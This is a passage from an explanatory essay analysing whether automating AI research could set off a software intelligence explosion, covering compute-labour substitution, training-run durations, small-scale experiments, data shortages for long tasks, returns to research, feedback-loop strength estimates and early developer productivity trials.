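Better records would fix some of these problems, but even perfect records of 2014–2024 would contain little evidence on whether more labour can make up for scarce compute. Chip prices fell and training runs grew throughout the period, which makes their effects hard to separate. No company increased its labour a thousandfold while its compute stayed fixed, and none could hire researchers who thought 50 times as fast.

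### When better software changes the inputs

The CES formula describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. An intelligence explosion would unfold over many months, and each improvement in software would change the inputs available for the next. Models based on Charles Jones's work on economic growth follow this feedback over time. In the notation of the AI Futures Project's model, where S is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, a simple version is:

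dS/dt = S^(1−β) × (S^g × K)^k × (S^d × L)^m

K and L are now the compute and AI labour available at the start, when S equals 1. The exponents k and m set how much each contributes to research. The exponent g measures how much better software increases the number of useful experiments, and d how much it increases the AI's research labour through cheaper, faster or smarter workers. With K and L fixed, progress accelerates if:

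g × k + d × m > β

Suppose, with made-up values, that k and m are both 0.5 and β is 0.8. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles AI labour but doesn't allow any more useful experiments, d is 1 and g is 0. The left side is then 0.5, which is less than β, so progress slows down. If each doubling also lets the company run twice as many useful experiments, g is 1 and the left side is 1, so progress accelerates. Progress would also accelerate with g at 0 if smarter AI raised d to 2, since the left side would again be 1.

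A Jones-style model can use the CES formula in place of its last two factors, as Whitfill and Wu's does. In their model, better software adds AI researchers but leaves experiment compute unchanged. They find that if labour and compute are complements, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

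That conclusion depends on the assumption that better software doesn't affect the number of experiments. If better software doubled both AI labour and the number of useful experiments, research effort would also double, whatever the value of ρ, because neither input would become scarce relative to the other. Whether an explosion followed would then depend on the returns to research. If the number of useful experiments grew more slowly than AI labour, experiments would again become the bottleneck.

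So the dispute over ρ is partly about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small models are informative enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and a shortage of chips matters much less. But if companies have to test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because a company would normally also use them to train a more capable frontier model. Greenblatt's suggestion of keeping the final model smaller would avoid this problem, at least for a while.

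### Experiments on compute budgets

Data on past budgets can't distinguish these possibilities, but a company could do so by deliberately varying labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. In one possible design, an AI company would randomly give similar teams a tenth of their usual compute, the usual amount or ten times as much. Within each group, it would give some teams ten times the usual labour, which is easier now that AI agents can supply part of it. After a few months, it would measure how much each team had reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard.

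With equal weights, the CES formula implies these gains from tenfold labour:

| Compute budget | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the usual amount | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| The usual amount | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Ten times the usual amount | 3.2 times | 3.6 times | 4.1 times |

If labour and compute are complements, extra labour should help teams with plenty of compute much more than teams with little. This pattern would be more informative than any single speed-up, because a small gain from labour at the usual compute budget could also mean that labour has a low weight.

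The company would then have to retrain large models with the improvements the low-budget teams had found. If most of the gains held at large scale, small experiments could substitute for near-frontier ones, and the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model would lose much of its support. If most of the gains disappeared, the number of near-frontier experiments would be the better measure of K. Only a few companies have enough chips for this step, and they may not want to publish the results.

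Researchers could gather evidence more easily by studying the history of important algorithms and checking whether most of the advances came from the organisations with the most compute, or from the same few people wherever they worked. That would give some idea of the relative importance of compute and talent, although the two are hard to separate because talented people also tend to join companies with many chips.

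A trial would also have limits. Teams in one company share discoveries, which would blur the differences between them. A few months might be too short for teams to learn how to use ten times the labour, so the trial could make labour and compute look more complementary than they would be in the long run. Today's agents also have poor research judgement, and we would learn little about the value of better researchers from adding more of them. Unless the company also varied compute by a large factor, a trial with ten times the labour would test the formula only near the top of the first table in this section, where the values of ρ give similar results. Forecasts for a thousand or a million times the labour would still require extrapolation.

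## How long experiments and training take

A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next still has to wait for it. Training also takes a minimum amount of time, because it improves a model in a long series of small steps that must happen in order, and extra chips can speed up each step only so far.

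### From hours to months

AI companies rarely say how long their internal experiments take, but published training runs of different sizes give a rough guide. The table uses figures from Epoch AI and lists each model's publication date.

| Model | Date | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODEFUSION, a small Microsoft coding model | Oct 2023 | 1/2,700,000 | 11 hours |
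| GPT-2 Medium, in a version by academic researchers | May 2022 | 1/24,000 | 7 days |
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | Feb 2023 | 1/38 | 21 days |
| Yi-Lightning (01.AI) | Oct 2024 | 1/14 | 30 days |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 1/68 | 15 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 1 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | Dec 2023 | 2.4 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 1.8 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 17 | 90 days |

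A small experiment therefore takes from hours to a week, a large test several weeks, and a frontier training run about three months. The smallest experiments are even quicker. The agents in the Kirgis study ran hundreds of them in six days.

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. In the table, all of that growth came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If it had continued at the same rate, runs would have reached about 180 days by February 2025, but Grok 3 took half that. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, released the same month, may have taken up to 165 days. The database has no runs published after July 2025, so it doesn't show whether the flagship models of 2026 took longer.

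Very long runs are wasteful because algorithms and chips keep improving. If a run has to finish on a given date, starting it earlier gives it more time but commits it to older technology. When technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length T gives a result proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch's median estimates are that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. That makes g about 1.4 a year and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months. Epoch expected frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, companies would need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

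The formula also implies that runs should get shorter as research speeds up. The longest worthwhile run falls to about two months with AI 2027's research progress multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, and to 13 days with the multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher.

### A chain of dependent experiments

Suppose a team needs five small experiments to develop an idea, and each depends on the result of the last. Each takes four days to code, seven to run and one to interpret. The team then does one large test, which also takes four days to code and one to interpret, but 21 to run. If the idea works, it goes into a 90-day final training run.

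| Stage | Days now | Days if coding takes no time | Days if coding and interpretation take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small experiments | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Large test | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Research total | 86 | 62 | 56 |
| Total with the final run | 176 | 152 | 146 |

Instant coding would make the research 1.4 times as fast, and making interpretation instant too would raise that to 1.5 times. To be five times as fast, the team would have to finish in 17 days, but the large test alone takes longer than that to run.

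Buying more chips would let the company pursue more ideas of this kind at once, but each would still take 56 days. To shorten that, the team could use extra chips to run follow-up experiments before earlier results arrive. If each experiment has three possible results, the team could run a follow-up for each alongside the original, completing two rounds in one week with four runs instead of two. Completing all five rounds in one week would take 121 runs instead of five, and it would work only if the team could list every possible result in advance.

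### How researchers shorten the cycle

Researchers save the most time by testing ideas on small models. The usual rule is to scale training data in proportion to model size, so a model a tenth the size needs about a hundredth of the compute. On the same chips, that would cut a seven-day experiment to less than two hours.

To predict how a change will perform in a large model, researchers train several small ones and fit a scaling law. In its simplest form, this is:

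error = floor + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, the floor is the prediction error that no amount of compute removes, and b determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. If the fit is good, a few short runs can replace one long run.

Stopping failed experiments early also saves time. If a team can recognise half of its experiments as failures a quarter of the way through, experiments planned for seven days take 4.4 days on average. Better algorithms also shorten experiments, as long as the models used in them don't have to become more capable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A run that took a week in 2019 would now take about 15 minutes. They credit this to better algorithms, although training time also depends on chip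 speed.

Final training runs can get shorter in the same way. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat months-long training as one of two major obstacles to runaway progress, and see shorter runs as a plausible way around it.

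### Training time after full automation

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow the acceleration of AI progress. It assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and is speeding up its own progress. Ignoring training time, the median estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. To go twice as fast overall, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, needing a second would make acceleration take twice as long.

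That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which runs are still long when AI takes over research and software is already doubling about once a month. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

| Doublings before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
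|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Part of the slowdown comes from having less compute for research, because the simulations with retraining give half the compute to training, while the others give all of it to research. But the simulations also let a company keep adding to one training run, and the delay would be longer if each new AI model had to be trained from scratch.

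Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when the explosion begins. In AI 2027, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes four months. Such a fast transition would probably require companies to have shortened their training runs already, or to make large gains without full retraining, for example by making a model cheaper to run or improving it in the later stages of training.

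Training time should have much less effect on when the superhuman coder arrives. Companies have always had to wait for their training runs, so past trends already include the delay. Training time becomes a new constraint only when the rest of the work speeds up.

### Whether small tests are enough

These shortcuts depend on small models being a reliable guide to large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important improvements raise efficiency much more at large scale. They were looking for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated.

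The researchers first removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of about 22-fold, but testing all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

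They then compared Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to a typical large compute budget for 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at scale, reduces it a further 3.7-fold. Including smaller improvements, the total gain they can account for is 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

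If they are right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from companies using the same ideas at ever larger scale. That part would stop in a software intelligence explosion, where training compute stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly says that better algorithms add the same capability at any compute budget if progress doesn't depend on scale, but may add much more at large budgets if it does.

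Small tests could also lead researchers to reject good ideas. The table shows a made-up case in which tenfold compute reduces the old method's error by 10% and the new method's by 15%.

| Training compute | Error with the old method | Error with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.30 |

A team that tested only the smallest model would drop the new method, but if it also tested the next smallest, it would see the gap closing and could predict that the new method would overtake the old one. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage using models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. So an improvement that depends on scale can still show up in small tests if researchers compare several sizes.

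Extrapolating from small models can go wrong, however. An influential scaling law from 2020 led developers to use too little data as models grew, partly because it was fitted to small models. Researchers corrected it in 2022. Small models also can't test methods that only work with a capable model. Davidson raised this worry about inventing reasoning models with GPT-2. Such methods would still require near-frontier experiments, which are the scarce input in one version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

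There are several reasons to doubt the 88% figure:

- The fits begin at about a millionth of the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate them, so a small error in the slope could change the result a lot. The two changes do still account for most of the gain when they vary the difference in slopes by 25%.
- Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and much less time tuning LSTMs at large scale, so the comparison may be unfair to the older design.
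- The 88% is a share of the gain they could reconstruct. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and they ran no experiments on training data.
- Statistical fits to historical models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that improvements which grow with scale had contributed very little.

The last objection is weaker than it looks. Newer models have generally also been larger, so a historical fit can't easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of greater scale. Controlled experiments avoid that problem but require extrapolating much further.

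Some evidence also suggests rapid progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues interpret Gundlach and colleagues' results as improvements of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. But the 700-fold fall in training time for a GPT-2-level model, which is very small by current standards, is also about 2.5-fold a year. That model is still much larger than the ones Gundlach and colleagues trained, though, and the period ends three years later than theirs.

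Scale dependence matters most once AI has automated research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers it possible that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. Scale dependence should have less effect on when the superhuman coder arrives, as long as companies keep increasing their training compute.

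### The shortage of training data for long tasks

A superhuman coder must complete projects that take people months. Models learned to write short programs from vast amounts of public code, but a finished program doesn't show how its developers built it. To learn how to run a long project, a model might need a record of the whole process, including abandoned designs, failed tests, messages between colleagues and changes of plan. Few such records exist, and companies keep most of them private.

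Long tasks also give slow feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If an attempt takes ten minutes, a developer can fit more than 50,000 rounds into a year, one after another. If it takes a week, only 52 fit. Running thousands of attempts side by side provides more examples per round but doesn't increase the number of rounds. It is also hard to tell from a single pass or fail after a week of work which of thousands of decisions caused it.

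If companies have to collect the missing data from people, this could take years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* attributes this view to Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He argues that AI research draws on many skills that people learn through experience and have never written down, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. He expects even ambitious efforts to record experts at work to take months, and the first attempts to fail. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where models practise tasks. He says a shortage of human experts severely limits this work, and that companies that rush it will "just produce slop".

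AI can make some of its own training data. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a model can generate many problems and solutions and keep only those that pass a test. This works well for mathematics and short programs. Developers can extend it to longer tasks by asking a model to rebuild existing software, since the original shows what the result should do. Such a project may take a person weeks, but developers can still check the result automatically. However, because these projects have clear goals, they give a model little practice in deciding what to build or noticing after a month that the plan was wrong.

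Models might also learn long tasks by getting better at short ones. A six-month project takes about 1,000 working hours. An AI that got each hour's work right 99% of the time and never noticed its mistakes would complete the project correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. For an 80% chance of success, it would need to get each hour right 99.98% of the time. In this simple model, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so better training on short tasks could lengthen horizons without examples of long ones. An AI that caught and fixed its own errors could succeed with a lower hourly success rate. The argument fails if long projects require skills that short tasks don't, and both Lifland and FutureSearch treated vague goals as a separate gap for that reason.

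Money might solve part of the problem. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer, and by some guesses data generation uses about 20% of their compute. They can also study their own researchers at work, which gives them better access to examples of AI research than of most other jobs.

Forethought argues that data shortages won't stop an intelligence explosion, but it finds it plausible that they will delay the automation of AI research. It says that code is plentiful but demonstrations of research taste are not, and that models still transfer little of what they learn in reinforcement learning to other kinds of task. Companies may have to build practice environments for most parts of the research process.

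Forethought is confident that progress will still accelerate afterwards. AI that invents new methods will have no textbooks or years of other people's code to learn them from, and will have to produce training data better than any human work. Forethought expects this to slow each step by a similar proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. That conclusion depends on the proportion staying roughly constant. If good data became harder to produce at every step, the later steps might not get any shorter.

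### Testing the argument against time horizons

So far, growth in time horizons hasn't slowed as they have lengthened. It should have if a lack of long examples were already holding AI back. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50% horizons of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR later corrected its method, which reduced recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, four doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a little over a year.

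This is evidence against a shortage that begins at tasks of a few hours. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that take months, because 16 hours is only two working days and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. According to Globaia, which charts METR's data up to April 2026, the 50% horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, it would reach one month of work around the middle of 2027 and six months in spring 2028. A slowdown before then would support the data argument, but METR would need longer tasks to detect it.

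METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and companies can generate training data most easily for this kind of work. AI could therefore keep improving at these tasks while still being unable to complete vaguer projects. The agents in the Kirgis study fit this pattern, since their engineering held up for days but their research judgement did not.

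## Why each further improvement may cost more research

Even with enough chips, time and data, a company's progress could slow because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up if research grows faster than the amount each improvement needs. In a software intelligence explosion, better software would make research grow that fast.

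### Why the loop speeds up or fades

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, the number of efficiency doublings gained from each doubling of cumulative effort. Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. The loop then works as follows:

1. AI researchers double software efficiency.
2. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers.
3. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.
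4. With twice the labour, that doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 1, the labour and the research needed both double, so the pace stays the same. The table shows three rounds for a value of r below 1 and one above 1, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Round | AI labour | Research needed at r = 0.7 | Time at r = 0.7 | Research needed at r = 1.5 | Time at r = 1.5 |
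|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 8.1 months | 1.6 | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 10.9 months | 2.5 | 3.8 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but at r = 1.5 AI labour grows faster than the difficulty, so each round is shorter than the last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines won't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion if returns diminish too quickly, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

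If r stayed at 1.5, the rounds would shorten so quickly that even an infinite number of them would take only 29 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each round takes has to fall rapidly towards zero. If a round could never take less than a month, every doubling from the ninth round on would take a month. Growth could then accelerate further only if each round brought more than a doubling.

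### Estimates from published research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used published papers to measure research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

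The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the dividing line of 1. The intervals for the other two fields start below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38, so the data for those fields are compatible with a loop that fades.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. The Transformer borrowed an important component, residual connections, from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the research that produced them. If effort in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than in the field being counted, the true r would be higher. On the other hand, the estimates come from years when training compute was growing quickly, so improvements that depend on scale would make r look too high. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would raise r if included.

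The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and found, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that each unit of AI progress has taken more research than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the research needed also rises every round in the table's r = 1.5 case.

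### Counting compute as a research input

Published papers mainly reflect the number of people doing research. But AI companies' research also uses compute, which would not grow in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 is the continuous yearly growth rate of software efficiency, which roughly tripled each year. Compute grew at a rate of 1.3 and staff at 0.85. The weights come from the share of research spending that goes to compute, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two-thirds. Spending shares are a reasonable guide to the weights if companies spend money where it helps most.

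This r measures the return to increasing labour and compute together. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling labour alone is worth only a third of a doubling of both, so the effective r is a third of the original figure. The estimates that ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the OpenAI estimate falls to 0.32, all well below 1.

The size of this reduction depends on the weight given to compute. The poll of six AI safety researchers implied a weight of only 0.22. With that weight, the effective r would be between 0.94 and 1.5, so the loop could either fade or accelerate. Smarter AI, or more useful experiments from better software, would raise the effective r further.

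### How strong the loop is now

All these calculations assume that AI has taken over research completely. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The condition is:

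(returns to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Their rough calculation goes as follows:

- Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1.
- Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's index score.
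- To sustain itself, the loop therefore needs those 4.5 points to double research effort, which takes about 15% more effort for each point.
- Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI help. That is a gain of about 9% a point.

By these figures, doubling software efficiency currently raises research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% the loop requires.

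Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely exaggerated. Labour is also only one input to research. However, Cunningham and colleagues used a fairly low estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The table repeats their calculation with the other estimates they list, keeping everything else the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Research effort needed per point | Loop strength at 9% a point (1 = self-sustaining) |
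|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models only) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 3-fold (central estimate) | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself, so the result depends heavily on a growth rate that outsiders can't measure well, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used for their recent models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

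Some evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Recent productivity gains may also be above the 9% average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold.

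OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI labour has become much more valuable to the company, but it also means research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. Unless algorithms are improving correspondingly faster, the returns to research are below 1.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief, an episode Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no further improvement to it could make training twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models faster to run, and less with designing new kinds of model.

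### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, thinks the loop is much weaker. In a September 2026 essay, he estimates that it would need to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress and eventually AI that improves itself without human help, but doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

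Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that the loop needs to be only 1.8 times as strong. However, another method in their paper can produce Naam's range. It estimates the research effort gained per index point as:

γ × (AI labour's share of research spending)

γ is the value of a more capable model, measured in extra copies of the old one. Older estimates put it at 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point on the index is worth as much as 15–30% more AI workers. If running those workers takes 10% of research spending, each point adds 1.5–3% to research effort, and the threshold of 15% is 5 to 10 times that.

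An estimate based on staff productivity can also fall near the bottom of Naam's range. If Anthropic's engineers do four times as much work, but labour has a third of the weight in research, total research effort has risen by 59%. That is about 3% for each of the 16 points, compounded, and the loop would need to be about five times as strong.

So Naam's range is plausible for a company where progress comes mostly from compute and AI labour is still a small expense. But nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to AI labour, and the estimates of γ come from a 2023 study that predates today's agents. If those estimates are right, AI labour would have to account for at least half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. That would be a large change from Dean's projection for AI 2027, in which agents use only 6% of the leading company's compute.

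Naam also cites OpenAI data on how often its agents finish research tasks without help. The data are good evidence against full automation soon, but weaker evidence about how strong the loop is. The loop depends on how much agents add to a researcher's output, and an agent that needs correcting every 15 minutes could still add a great deal.

A broader reply is that the loop could strengthen suddenly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within a few years. The comparison is useful for research that AI can do by persistence and quick checking, but not for experiments that need scarce chips, because a mathematical proof requires no such experiments.

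Chan and colleagues interpret the same evidence more optimistically than Naam. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they write that productivity gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. This fits the comparison of 9% with 15%, but that comparison treats a self-reported gain in staff productivity as a gain in total research effort.

### How large an acceleration could be

Chan and colleagues also work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They use the equation:

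dS/dt = c × S^(1 + λ − β)

S is software quality, c is a constant, λ is the return to extra researchers, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. r is λ/β. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of S takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

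The calculation explicitly leaves out compute bottlenecks. Cutting λ to a third of its value, to match Ho and Whitfill's reduction, would make each doubling take 46% longer than the last. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, reaching ten times the pace would take about 32 months.

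Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses simulations to cover a wider range of possibilities. They begin when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies working 30 times as fast, while compute stays constant. Three inputs matter most:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
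- The effective r, after adjustments for compute bottlenecks and for AI getting smarter, lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, and r falls to zero on the way there.

The table gives the estimated chances of fitting several years of AI progress into a short period. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, including the part due to growing compute.

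| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Forethought calculates roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in AI 2027's takeoff supplement. That forecast is therefore possible, but faster than most of the simulations. Some of the simulations' assumptions favour speed, such as a constant elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute and no pauses for safety checks, while holding compute constant favours slower progress. How much software can improve before it reaches its limits is largely guesswork, but it determines whether ten years of progress in one year is possible.

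The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software supplied half of recent progress, making software progress eight times as fast would produce four years' worth of overall progress a year, even with no growth in compute. A company starting at that pace could make three years of progress in one without speeding up further, as long as the pace didn't fall too quickly.

Hardware could also create feedback loops, since AI could design better chips, and AI and robots could build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress. If it didn't, the chip loops could help, but more slowly.

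### What a weak loop can still do

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress as long as outside inputs keep growing. If its strength is 0.5, better AI adds five units of algorithmic progress for every ten that people and new chips produce. Those five lead to another 2.5, and so on, so the total approaches 20. In general, a loop of strength f eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − f).

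The table applies this to a superhuman coder that would be four years away without AI help. It assumes that algorithms account for half of progress and that the higher pace holds from the start.

| Loop strength | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Naam's estimate of 10 times too weak) | 1.11 times | 1.06 times | 2.5 months |
| 0.2 (Naam's estimate of 5 times too weak) | 1.25 times | 1.13 times | 5 months |
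| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues' central figures) | 2.3 times | 1.6 times | 19 months |

The last row is probably too high, since the engineers overestimated their productivity and the pace would take time to build up. But the table assumes the loop gets no stronger over the four years. A forecaster who extrapolates recent progress should also count only part of the time saved, because recent trends already include some help from AI.

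The same distinction applies after full automation. At r = 0.7, the three doublings in the earlier example take 25 months. With a workforce of constant size, they would have taken 66 months, so the loop saves more than three years even though it weakens.

A large initial speed-up can also outweigh the fading for a while. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation in which the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years of progress, even with r at 0.7 and no growth in compute. That figure assumes AI goes straight from giving no help to doing all the research. In practice, earlier AI would have found many of the easy improvements, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 2.5 years.

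## How much faster AI makes individual engineers and researchers

The strength of the loop depends partly on how much faster AI makes individual researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold figure from Anthropic's own staff. Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a 13-fold time saving, partly because AI tools have improved and partly because the studies measure different things.

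### METR's trial of experienced developers

The most careful measurement, though now old, comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

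Each developer listed tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. Because they defined the tasks before the toss, producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces would not by itself count as a speedup. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

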